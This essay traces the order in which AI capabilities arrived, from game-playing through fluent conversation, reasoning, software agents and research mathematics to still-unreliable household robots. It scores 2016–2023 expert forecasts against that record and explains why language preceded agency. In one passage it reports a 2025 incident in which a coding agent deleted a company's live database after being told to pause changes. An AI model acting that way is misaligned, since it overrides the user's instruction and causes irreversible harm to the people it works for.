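# The order in which AI capabilities arrived and what it means for safety strategy

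## What it means for a capability to arrive, and the order so far

AI systems learned to play video games and board games in the 2010s. Around 2020 they began to write fluent prose, and a few years later they began to work through hard problems step by step. By 2026 they were repairing software with little help and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. At the end of that year, robots still could not reliably tidy a living room unattended.

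The order in which capabilities arrive matters for AI safety because it affects which harms come first and how much researchers can learn from weaker systems before stronger ones exist. Each harm requires particular abilities. Telephone fraud requires a convincing voice, while breaking into a company's network without human help requires something much closer to independent action.

### How these systems learn

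Almost all of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the outputs by some measure.

Pretraining scores a network on how well it predicts the next piece of text. If a recipe breaks off after "beat the eggs and fold in the", an untrained network rates "flour" and "parliament" as about equally likely. The training program compares that guess with the real next word and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that "flour" scores a little higher next time. Developers repeat this across a very large collection of writing. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, puts the collection for Meta's Llama 3 at about 15 trillion pieces of text. The result is a language model, which learns things like grammar and geography without being taught them directly because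 they help it predict text.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. In an Atari video game, the actions are joystick movements and the score is the one shown on the screen. The method stalls when almost no attempt scores. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel about a project there in which a system tried to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Random typing and clicking so rarely achieved anything that the system had almost nothing to learn from.

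A reward is verifiable when a program can check whether the task was done correctly. If the task is to write code that sorts a list of names, a program can run the code on a few lists and check whether the names come out in order. No program can check the quality of a letter of condolence this way.

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, add that agents use tools and need relatively little human intervention. When a user asks about trains to Lyon, a chatbot lists some, while an agent opens the railway's site, compares the fares and buys a seat.

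### Four meanings of "AI can do this"

When people say that AI can do a task, they may be describing any of at least four different situations. Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and its programmer hands the bug to an AI system.

The claim that a capability has arrived may rest on a demonstration, such as a company's film of its system finding and repairing a faulty line of code. The film shows that a repair is possible but very little else, because viewers do not learn how many attempts came before it or who chose the fault.

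Or the system may succeed about half the time, repairing fifty of a hundred such faults collected by evaluators. Many published measurements of agents use this success rate, including the best-known estimates of how long a task an AI system can complete. A 50% system already saves work for a programmer who was going to check every repair anyway, but it is close to useless for one who hoped to avoid checking.

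A system succeeds reliably when the programmer can hand it a fault without supervising the repair. There is no agreed success rate for this. Repairing 95% of faults might be enough for broken links on a help page, but for payment code the shop would want far fewer failures and would also want to know what damage they caused.

Wide use begins when shops routinely hand over such faults. Price, habit, law and trust all affect it, so it can come years after reliability, or before it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by February 2026. The same systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in longer tasks.

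Household robotics has unusually good data on how far apart these meanings can be. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) set competitors 100 household tasks in a simulator, ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. An attempt counts as a full success only if it meets every condition of the goal (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*). *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 1,000 attempts by one system, which completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once but only 45.4% of the attempts. Its average score, which gives credit for partly finished work, reached 0.8 out of 1 on only 34 tasks. Someone could truthfully report that this system does 88 household tasks, or that it fails more often than it succeeds. The developers ran these attempts themselves on public test cases, but the success rate is believable because the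 second-place entry, described in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), completed 41.2% of attempts on the organisers' private cases.

From here on, a capability is a kind of task that an AI system can do at a stated level of success. It arrives on the date when a public system can first do the task at that level, whether or not many people use it. An arrival date means little unless the level is stated. A single success counts only when one is all that anyone needs, as with a mathematical proof. For work that people want to hand over, the system has to succeed reliably.

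### Conversation and action

The argument about safety depends mostly on two capabilities, fluent conversation and reliable autonomous action, which are easy to confuse because the same products now offer both. Fluent conversation is open-ended dialogue in natural language that people find coherent and useful. Reliable autonomous action is completing multi-step tasks that have real effects, with a high success rate and without human correction.

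In conversation, a system can suggest a flight and a hotel in a turn or two. To book the trip, it has to get the dates right, search several sites, find a hotel near the venue, enter the passport details, pay, and save the receipts. This can take dozens of steps, and a wrong date near the start makes the later bookings wrong too. He et al. describe the same problem in robots, where later operations depend on earlier ones and small control errors accumulate.

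In a conversation, the traveller also catches most of the system's mistakes. If the hotel does not exist, she finds out with one search. When the system acts alone, nobody checks its work between steps, so it has to detect its own errors. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robotics company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home robot that will come with basic autonomy. For harder chores, owners can schedule a human expert to supervise it remotely. NEO may well fold the laundry with that help, but this would not be evidence that it can act autonomously.

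Mistakes in action are also harder to undo. A traveller can ignore a bad suggestion, but she may not get a refund on the wrong ticket. Qiao and colleagues describe a worse case from July 2025, when an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database even though the user had told it to pause code changes. The platform hurriedly added safeguards, including a separation between the databases developers experiment on and those the business depends on, which limits how much an agent can destroy by accident.

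The line between the two is not always clear. Bad medical advice can do harm in a single turn, but only if the patient acts on it, and the patient has a chance to decide against it.

### The sequence

In his conversation with Patel, Karpathy says the field turned to reinforcement learning on Atari games around 2013, and he recalls that for two to four years everyone seemed to be training systems on games. That period ended in 2019, when OpenAI's system beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2. Fluent text followed in 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, which could write passable paragraphs on most subjects. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022.

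The next change came when developers let models produce written reasoning, the text a model generates while working on a problem and before answering. Bengio and colleagues credit this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science, and note that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school pupils. They also found that, as of February 2026, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Agents have since gone well beyond that.

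Research mathematics arrived that autumn. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians checked the proof with several programs, and it passed.

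The best evidence from late 2026 on robots in real homes is a trial by the California company Figure, which sent its robots into 30 homes they had never entered to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes strict scoring, in which the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, partial work received no credit, and a single safety intervention by a human made the trial a failure. Still, 56% on three chores is far short of general housework, and Figure ran the test itself after training the robots on the same chores elsewhere.

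| Period | Capability | What marks it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2019 | Game-playing systems | Learning Atari games by trial and reward, from about 2013 | Patel |
| 2020–2022 | Fluent text | GPT-3, then ChatGPT | OpenAI's announcements |
| 2024–2025 | Step-by-step reasoning | Gold-medal standard on Olympiad questions | Bengio and colleagues |
| 2025–2026 | Software agents | Some half-hour programming tasks done reliably by February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues |
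| 2026 | Research mathematics | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Williams |
| Not yet arrived in late 2026 | General household robotics | 56% of trials on three chores in unfamiliar homes | Salvador |

These dates rest on different thresholds, and some would change if the thresholds did. Mathematics qualifies on individual successes, which is fair because a theorem needs only one proof and a failed attempt wastes only time and computation. By contrast, folding one towel in a hundred would not be enough for a robot to qualify.

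Robots come earlier in the order if a demonstration counts as arrival. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), robots had already folded laundry and cleared tables by April 2025, more than a year before the Riemann proof. The company thought the bigger problem was doing even a simple task in a new place. Robots also come earlier if a narrow task counts. Salvador reports that an earlier Figure robot fetched and positioned more than 90,000 metal parts over about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025. It worked behind extra safety barriers, and the job hardly varied. Housework in unfamiliar homes arrived late, but that doesn't mean robot capabilities in general did.

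Agents came before fluent text if an agent is any system that chooses actions towards a goal, because systems that play Atari do this. Karpathy counts these game players as a first round of agents, and regards that round as a misstep. Agents that act in open settings, such as a web browser or a company's code, came after language. The common remark that AI got language before agency is true only of these later agents.

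These abilities also arrived gradually, so the date given for each depends on the threshold chosen. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude could not settle the Riemann hypothesis but produced a new related result. Larchenko and colleagues won the 2025 household contest with an average score of 0.260 out of 1, and a year later their new system scored 0.371 on the same 50 tasks.

The capabilities also overlap. For 14 of the 100 simulated chores, the same team let GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, steer the robot in place of the system they had trained for the job. Astra averaged 0.639 on those chores and the specialised system 0.108. The comparison is biased in Astra's favour, because the team picked the 14 after seeing it do better on them, but it still shows that a model best known for text and code can do some simulated chores. A different group, whose results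 He and colleagues summarise, tried Astra once on each of the 100 chores and completed 37%. Preparation and execution together took an average of more than 400 minutes per chore, compared with about six minutes for people steering the same simulated robot by hand.

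## What forecasters expected and how their order compares with the record

For decades, many people in AI assumed that open-ended conversation would be one of the last capabilities to arrive. Conversation can turn to any subject, from a divorce to a chess problem, so they reasoned that a machine that could keep up would need to know and work out anything a person can. They expected such a machine to be already capable of most other intellectual work.

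### The Turing test and "AI-complete"

The best-known form of this idea comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, and in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a machine and a person and has to pick out the person.

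Turing chose typed messages to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, so that a machine would not lose for lacking skin or a voice. He also liked that the interrogator could bring up almost any field of human activity, from sonnets to arithmetic.

He then predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. A machine could therefore meet his standard by fooling three interrogators in ten.

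At the end of the paper, Turing suggested two ways researchers could begin. They could start with an abstract activity like chess, or they could give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child. He did not say that conversation would come last, and he thought researchers should try both approaches because he did not know which was right.

Later researchers were more definite. Programmers at MIT and Stanford called a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require general human-level intelligence. They adapted the term from "NP-complete", which describes a family of hard computing problems where a fast solution to one would give a fast solution to all. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, gives two examples in its entry *AI-complete*: seeing as well as a person, and understanding and speaking a language as well as a person. It adds that every attempt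 to solve these problems up to 2003 had failed because they seemed to need so much context and intelligence.

In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy tried to define the idea precisely and offered a proof that the Turing test is AI-complete. Roughly, a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and every other AI problem can be efficiently converted into it. The Turing test seems to qualify because an interrogator can pose any problem that can be put into words. A machine that always answered as well as a person would have solved all of them.

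The argument is weakest at the word "always", because it holds only if the machine never falls short, whatever the interrogator asks. Turing's own forecast was about an average interrogator with five minutes to ask questions.

### A language model passes the test

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the experiment with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then decided which one was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

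| System | Instructions | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Act as a shy young person who uses slang | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | The same | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Only to convince the interrogator | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Only to convince the interrogator | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Only to convince the interrogator | 21% |

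A system that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%. GPT-4.5 with its persona scored well above that, so interrogators picked it more often than they picked the real people. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not just guessing. By Turing's standard of 30%, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 passed overall even without the persona, about 25 years later than he forecast.

The interrogators were not very demanding. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who did best said something bizarre to see how the other side would react, or typed commands that people use to make chatbots ignore their instructions. A longer test with expert interrogators would have been harder to pass, so the experiment does not weaken Yampolskiy's argument about an unlimited interrogation.

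It does count against the practical expectation people attached to the label, that a machine able to pass for a person in ordinary conversation could also do nearly everything else. In early 2025, when Jones and Bergen published, agents could still reliably finish only very short programming tasks, so passing for a stranger in a five-minute chat turned out to require much less than general human-level intelligence.

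### What AI researchers expected in 2016

By the time language models arrived, few machine-learning researchers seem to have held the older view, judging by a survey from mid-2016, four years before GPT-3. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey asked each respondent about a few of 32 specific tasks. It counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

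The figures below are medians, the number of years after which the combined forecast gives an even chance.

| Task | What would count | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Play new levels better than the best humans | 3 |
| Laundry | Fold as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 5.6 |
| StarCraft 2 | Beat the best human players at least half the time | 6 |
| Translation | Match a bilingual person with no training as a translator | 8 |
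| Simple Python code | Write readable code for tasks such as sorting a list | 8.2 |
| LEGO | Build any set from its instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | 8.4 |
| School essay | Earn high grades in history and pass plagiarism detectors | 9.6 |
| 5 km race | Beat the fastest human runners with a two-legged robot | 11.8 |
| Putnam competition | Match the best entrants in a very hard student mathematics contest | 33.8 |
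| Research mathematics | Routinely and autonomously find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 |

The researchers did not expect language to come before physical skill. They estimated that translation, essay writing and answering questions from the internet were about 7 to 10 years away, with some robot tasks coming sooner and others later. Taken literally, their estimates had robots folding laundry in 2022 and computers translating like an ordinary bilingual person in 2024.

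Forecasters expected mathematics to come long after everything else in the table. They placed the Putnam competition 28 years after laundry, and research mathematics another decade after that.

Their estimates for whole jobs follow a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues split these by the region where respondents had studied. Truck driving and retail sales came first in every region, at 10 to 20 years, followed by surgery at 31 to 46 years. AI research, the respondents' own job, came last, at 80 years or more.

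### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 researchers and again in October 2023 with 2,778, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release. The 2023 survey, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), added several new tasks, including some that people had begun to imagine AI doing alone. The combined forecast put electrical wiring in a new house 17 years away, publishable theorems 22 years away, and a famous unsolved problem in mathematics 27 years away. When asked which existing job would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named one in the category "computer and mathematical" (91 answers), followed by the life, physical and social sciences (77).

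The 91 answers are a plurality but far from a majority of the 774 people who took that part of the survey. The category is also the respondents' own occupation, and people may find it easier to see what is difficult about a job they know. Still, the ranking of tasks is consistent with these answers, with an electrician's work ahead of a mathematician's.

The release of ChatGPT hardly changed this. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares the 2022 and 2023 answers from people asked when AI would have an even chance of being able to do each task. Their estimate for writing a bestselling novel came about six years closer, while the one for proving publishable theorems barely moved.

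The survey's example of a famous unsolved problem was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, three years after the survey and 24 years ahead of the forecast.

The proof does not strictly meet the question's condition that the AI system solve the problem "without more input from humans", because Alpöge was closely involved. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the researchers would very probably not have answered "three years" even if the question had allowed a mathematician to help,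 so they still misjudged how soon AI could do the mathematics.

### Did the experts get the order right?

Experts can be wrong about a few striking cases and still have a good sense of the overall order. Levermore (2023) tested this on the 2016 survey and judged that AI had publicly achieved ten of its 32 tasks by February 2023. The experts' probabilities implied about nine, so their forecast of the overall pace was close.

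Levermore then gave the experts a Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Levermore rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. The experts gave AI a 90% chance of being able to win the World Series of Poker, and he judged that it could, so the squared error is only 0.01. They gave laundry 50%, which produces an error of 0.25 whether or not AI can do it. They gave writing simple Python code 10%, and AI managed it, so the error is 0.81.

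The average score was 0.21. To test whether the order mattered, Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, so that laundry might get the dates forecast for poker. The average rose to 0.31. He tentatively concluded that the experts had some idea which areas would advance fastest.

That comparison makes the experts look better than they were, because Levermore used a single shuffle that happened to score badly. Across all possible shuffles of his rounded figures, the average score is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts did. Someone who gave every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although choosing 31% would have required knowing in advance that ten of the 32 would happen. The experts' order probably contained some information, but this test is weak evidence for it.

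The scoring also depends on debatable judgements. Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks achieved was 7 to 15. Three months after ChatGPT's release, he marked the school essay as not yet achieved, though many history teachers would have disagreed.

His most useful finding is that text and coding had progressed faster than the experts expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Three of the seven tasks that the experts had given a 50% chance were games, and he judged that AI had achieved none of them.

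The survey asked what a well-funded lab could do if it tried, but Levermore could only count what labs had publicly done. This matters for games because interest in them fell after 2019, as the field turned to language, and some of these tasks may have been feasible for years without anyone finishing them. Laundry is different because several companies have worked hard on it and would have announced success.

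### The order up to late 2026

Levermore's cut-off came too early to test the forecasts for mathematics. The table below takes ten of the 2016 tasks up to late 2026.

| Task | 2016 forecast (years) | When AI reached it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | By February 2023 | Levermore |
| Fold laundry | 5.6 | Not yet | Figure's home trial |
| Answer simple factual questions | 7.2 | By February 2023 | Levermore |
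| Transcribe speech | 7.8 | By February 2023 | Levermore |
| Translate | 8 | 2023–2025 | Judgement |
| Write simple Python code | 8.2 | By February 2023 | Levermore |
| Build any LEGO set | 8.4 | Not yet | Inferred from household robots |
| Write a school essay | 9.6 | 2023–2025 | Judgement |
| Match the best in the Putnam | 33.8 | 2023–2025 | Inferred from Olympiad results |
| Research mathematics | 43.4 | November 2026 | Riemann proof |

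Some of these entries are more certain than others. Figure's robots folded only towels, and not reliably, which is well short of folding everything a shop employee does. A robot that cannot reliably put away toys is unlikely to be able to assemble any LEGO set. Levermore judged that translation and essays had not arrived by February 2023, but chatbots now do both routinely. The Putnam date is based on gold-medal results at the Olympiad, a different contest.

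A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. The simplest kind is calculated by comparing the tasks in pairs. The experts correctly expected poker to come before translation, but they were wrong to expect laundry before Python code. Ten tasks make 45 pairs. Ten of these can't be scored because both tasks fall in the same period. Of the remaining 35, the experts had 24 right and 11 wrong.

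The number of right pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, divided by the total, is (24 − 11) / 35, or 0.37. Statisticians call this figure Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. It would be 1 if every pair were right, 0 if the experts had done no better than chance, and −1 if every pair were wrong.

The doubtful cases move the result a good deal.

| Change | Right | Wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
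| None | 24 | 11 | 0.37 |
| Research mathematics has not arrived, because a mathematician guided the proof | 24 | 9 | 0.45 |
| The school essay arrived with ChatGPT in 2022 | 21 | 12 | 0.27 |
| A demonstration is enough for laundry, which then arrived by April 2025 | 26 | 7 | 0.58 |
| Angry Birds and StarCraft join the list as not yet reached | 25 | 26 | −0.02 |
| Laundry and LEGO leave the list | 18 | 1 | 0.89 |

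The correlation depends most on which tasks are included. The experts expected AI to reach the Angry Birds and StarCraft milestones early, but Levermore judged that it had reached neither by February 2023. If AI still cannot do these tasks, adding them removes the correlation. If it learned to do both between 2023 and 2025, the correlation with them included is 0.22, still well below the original.

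Using all 32 tasks avoids the selection problem, but the comparison then has to stop at Levermore's cut-off. Pairing each of the ten tasks he judged achieved with each of the 22 he judged not achieved gives 220 pairs. By the medians he used, the experts ordered 105 pairs correctly and 57 incorrectly, and expected both tasks at the same time in the other 58. The correlation is 0.30, so the experts' forecasts predicted the order only weakly.

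Ten of the 11 pairs that the experts put in the wrong order involve one of the two robot tasks, laundry and LEGO. Among the other eight tasks, they misordered only one pair, expecting translation slightly before simple code.

### Which parts of the order were unexpected

That near-perfect score for the other eight tasks hides the experts' largest error. They correctly placed research mathematics last among those eight, but they expected it around 2059, and the Riemann proof came 33 years earlier. A rank correlation measures only order, so this error doesn't lower the score. It shows up only when mathematics is compared with physical work. In 2016 the experts expected laundry almost 38 years before publishable mathematics, and in 2023 they still expected house wiring five years before it, but mathematics came before both.

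The other surprise was how slowly robots gained manual skill. Forecasters expected robots to fold laundry by early 2022, but nearly five years later no robot working in an unfamiliar home folds it like a shop employee. This would not have surprised everyone, because roboticists had argued since the 1980s that skills people find effortless are the hardest to build.

The arrival of useful language systems was much less surprising. Simple coding and answers to open-ended factual questions came a few years ahead of the 2016 forecasts, and essays came about on time or a little early. The researchers also expected these abilities long before general human-level AI. They put good answers to open-ended questions about ten years away, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people 45 years away. Anyone who still believed that conversation was AI-complete, as Turing's successors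 did, would have put the two dates close together and been surprised when conversation arrived well before human-level intelligence.

It is harder to say whether the experts expected language before agency, though many writers on AI safety had assumed that advanced AI would be an agent from the start. Almost nothing on the 2016 list resembles the work of a modern software agent. The nearest task is telephone banking, which includes services such as ordering a customer a replacement card. The experts put it 8.2 years away, the same as simple Python code and earlier than the school essay. So they saw no great difference between talking to a customer and acting on the customer's behalf.

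In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers new questions about what AI could do without further human help. These included when it could build a website that takes payments, and when it could find and repair a security flaw in widely used software. The researchers gave AI at least an even chance of building the website by 2028. They expected AI to do this kind of independent computer work well before a robot could wire a house.

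## Why fluent conversation came first

Conversation arrived years before the ability to act for people, though researchers in the 2016 survey had expected no great gap between talking to a bank's customer and acting for that customer. The main reason is that a system learning from ordinary text gets feedback on every word, while an agent that starts from nothing can act thousands of times before it gets any useful feedback. People were also willing to use conversational systems that made mistakes.

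### What a model learns from one sentence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each point, it uses the preceding tokens to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, the loss at each point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose the training text includes the sentence "She put the kettle on." The probabilities below are invented, but a partly trained model might produce similar ones.

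| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | put | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| She put | the | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| She put the | kettle | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| She put the kettle | on | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| She put the kettle on | . | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The average loss is 2.46. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and each halving of that probability adds about 0.69. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 at every position. The loss is highest at "kettle" because so many words can follow "She put the".

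The program then works out whether slightly increasing each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, would raise or lower the loss. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After one such step, "kettle" might have a probability of 0.006 and a loss of 5.12. This gain is tiny, but each of the other tokens in the collection adds another.

Each correction also adjusts the model's score for every token. The model computes these raw scores before converting them into probabilities. With this loss, training pushes the true token's score up in proportion to one minus its probability, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to its own probability. Suppose that after "She put the", the model gave the true token, "kettle", a probability of 0.005 and gave "book" 0.03. The upward push on "kettle" is then 0.995, and the downward push on "book" is 0.03. One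 word of text therefore corrects tens of thousands of scores at once, and nobody has to grade the model's output.

Much of the training text is conversation, in interviews, plays, forum threads and advice columns, so a model that gets better at predicting it also gets better at producing plausible replies. Karpathy told Patel that pretraining does two separate things, storing knowledge and building general procedures, such as continuing a pattern after seeing a few examples. A conversational system needs both the knowledge and the procedures.

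### What an agent learns from one attempt

An agent that starts with random weights has no example of the correct next action to compare with its own. Suppose it has to book a flight by filling in nine boxes on a web form and then pressing a button. At each of these ten steps it can do 20 things, only one of which is right, and it gets a reward only if all ten steps are right. Its chance of succeeding by clicking at random is (1/20)¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. At a thousand attempts a second, the first reward would take about 320 years. Until then every attempt scores the same, so training has nothing to reinforce.

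The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the agent can fill in the nine boxes in any order, the chance rises to about one in 28 million, and the first reward comes after about eight hours. That is feasible for one form, but the agent would have to start over on the next website.

Even when a reward arrives, it carries little information. Karpathy described this to Patel as sucking supervision through a straw. After a minute of work the system gets a single number, and training uses it to reinforce every step of a successful attempt, including any mistakes.

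An agent that starts with some competence succeeds far more often. If it picks the right action half the time at each step, it will complete the form about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds about once in nine, and learning from reward becomes practical. A language model can supply some of this competence because it has seen many uses of the words that label the boxes, such as "Departing from".

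### The computer-using agents of 2016 to 2018

Labs tried to build agents before they had fluent language models. They started with games, where rewards are frequent. In Pong, a paddle that moves at random sometimes hits the ball, and the score changes every few seconds.

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) tried to extend this method to everything a person can do on a computer. It packaged a thousand games and browser tasks so that an agent could see the screen and operate a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could apply its experience to unfamiliar tasks. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder, told MIT Technology Review that the most important product would be general-purpose learning algorithms, which others could then apply to robotics and language. He expected progress in language to follow from systems that learned by acting, but capable agents were instead built from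 language models.

Reinforcement learning worked well on games. After an hour of training, an agent scored +17 at a speeded-up version of Pong, on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11. On some browser tasks, though, the agent rarely stumbled on a reward, which OpenAI called a difficult exploration problem. On a screen of 1,024 by 768 pixels, a random click has about one chance in 262 of landing on a button of 100 by 30 pixels, and ten such clicks in the right order have about one chance in 10²⁴. OpenAI overcame this by training the agents to copy recordings of people.

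For *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) paid people to write questions and record themselves finding the answers on real websites, and saved copies of the pages so that agents could practise on them. Agents trained by imitation and reward completed a range of the tasks. However, the paper concluded that a large gap remained between agents and people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

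A year later, in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) tried to shorten the search for rewards. They used web pages of 160 by 210 pixels and gave a reward only for a fully correct result. One group of agents copied ten human demonstrations per task and then learned from reward. For the other group, they turned the demonstrations into outlines, such as "click an email title, click Forward, type an address, click Send", and let the agents explore only actions that fitted an outline.

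| Task | Steps | Copying, then reward | Search limited by outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on one named social-media post | 2 | 15% | 100% |
| Handle an email inbox | 4 | 43% | 99% |
| Tick 5 to 12 boxes and submit | 13 | 0% | 84% |
| Act on every matching post | 12 | 1% | 0% |

Both groups used the same kind of network, so most of the improvement came from the way the agents explored. Liu and colleagues attribute only part of it to rare rewards. The copying agents had also overfitted to their demonstrations, and some pressed Submit before ticking all the boxes. In the last row, even the limited search failed.

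Sparse reward was not an absolute barrier either. In 2019 *Learning to Navigate the Web* reported agents that reached 100% on several of the harder World of Bits tasks, including forms with up to 100 elements, without human demonstrations. The agents learned by first practising on smaller, artificially generated instructions. But the benchmark used small, prepared pages, which are much easier to handle than a real website the agent has never seen.

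By then OpenAI had marked the Universe code as deprecated and was directing its users to Retro, a library of video games.

### Why language had to come first

Karpathy, who worked on both projects, told Patel in 2025 that they were far too early. In his account, the rewards were too sparse and the networks lacked good representations, the internal patterns that let a network treat "Departing from" and "Leaving from" as the same thing. He thinks researchers had to get these representations from a language model before an agent could learn anything useful by trial and error.

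Shunyu Yao, who built some of the first language-model agents, gives a similar history in *The Second Half* (2025). He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment in which the agent practises, and the prior, which is what the agent can already do before it practises. Researchers had concentrated on algorithms, and OpenAI added a focus on environments. Almost everyone neglected the prior and trained agents from scratch, but Yao now considers it the most important of the three.

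Yao also explains why the same models could talk before they could act. Pretraining on internet text gave them a good prior for chatting but a weaker one for controlling a computer or playing a video game, because those activities look much less like the text. He saw this in 2019 when he trained GPT-2 to play text adventures. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and the skill did not carry over to the next one. In his view, agents began to generalise only when they could also reason in words before each action, such as working out that a dungeon is dangerous and that a locked chest might hold a weapon.

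### From text predictor to conversational partner

A pretrained model needed much less work to become a good conversational partner. On its own, it only continues text. Given "How do I descale a kettle?", it may answer, or it may add more questions about kettles, because lists of questions are also common on the internet.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this. People first wrote good responses to a variety of requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them with the same next-token loss as before, a step known as instruction tuning. People then ranked several of the model's responses to the same request, and a second network learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the model to produce responses that the second network scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

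Human raters preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. This fell to about 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the kind of response wanted, so GPT-3 already had some of the ability, and good prompting could bring it out. These figures measure what raters liked, which is not quite the same as whether the responses were true.

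Karpathy told Patel that this paper "blew my mind". He had not expected a text predictor to turn into an assistant after so little extra training, or to keep its knowledge from pretraining. The speed of the change suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed to be an assistant during pretraining.

InstructGPT relied on reinforcement learning too, but sparse reward was not a problem because a second network scored every response. It also started from GPT-3, which could already write responses worth ranking. A random network would have produced strings of unrelated tokens, and people would have had no reason to prefer one to another.

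### Why people could use it before it was reliable

Conversation also had a market advantage because users catch most mistakes themselves. A system that gives a good answer four times out of five is useful for recipes but too unreliable to pay invoices unsupervised.

Karpathy's habits show that this applies to experts as well. In October 2025 he told Patel that he mostly used AI for autocomplete when programming. He chose the place in the code and typed the first few letters, and the model suggested the rest. He used agents only for some types of code. He describes an "autonomy slider" that people gradually move towards more automation as more of the work can be automated.

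Demand can't explain the whole order in which capabilities arrived. In 2017, plenty of people would have paid for a program that booked flights, and OpenAI was trying to build agents that could do it. Users' tolerance of mistakes better explains why conversation spread so fast once it worked, and why companies could sell it while its answers were still often wrong.

### Sutton's case for experience first

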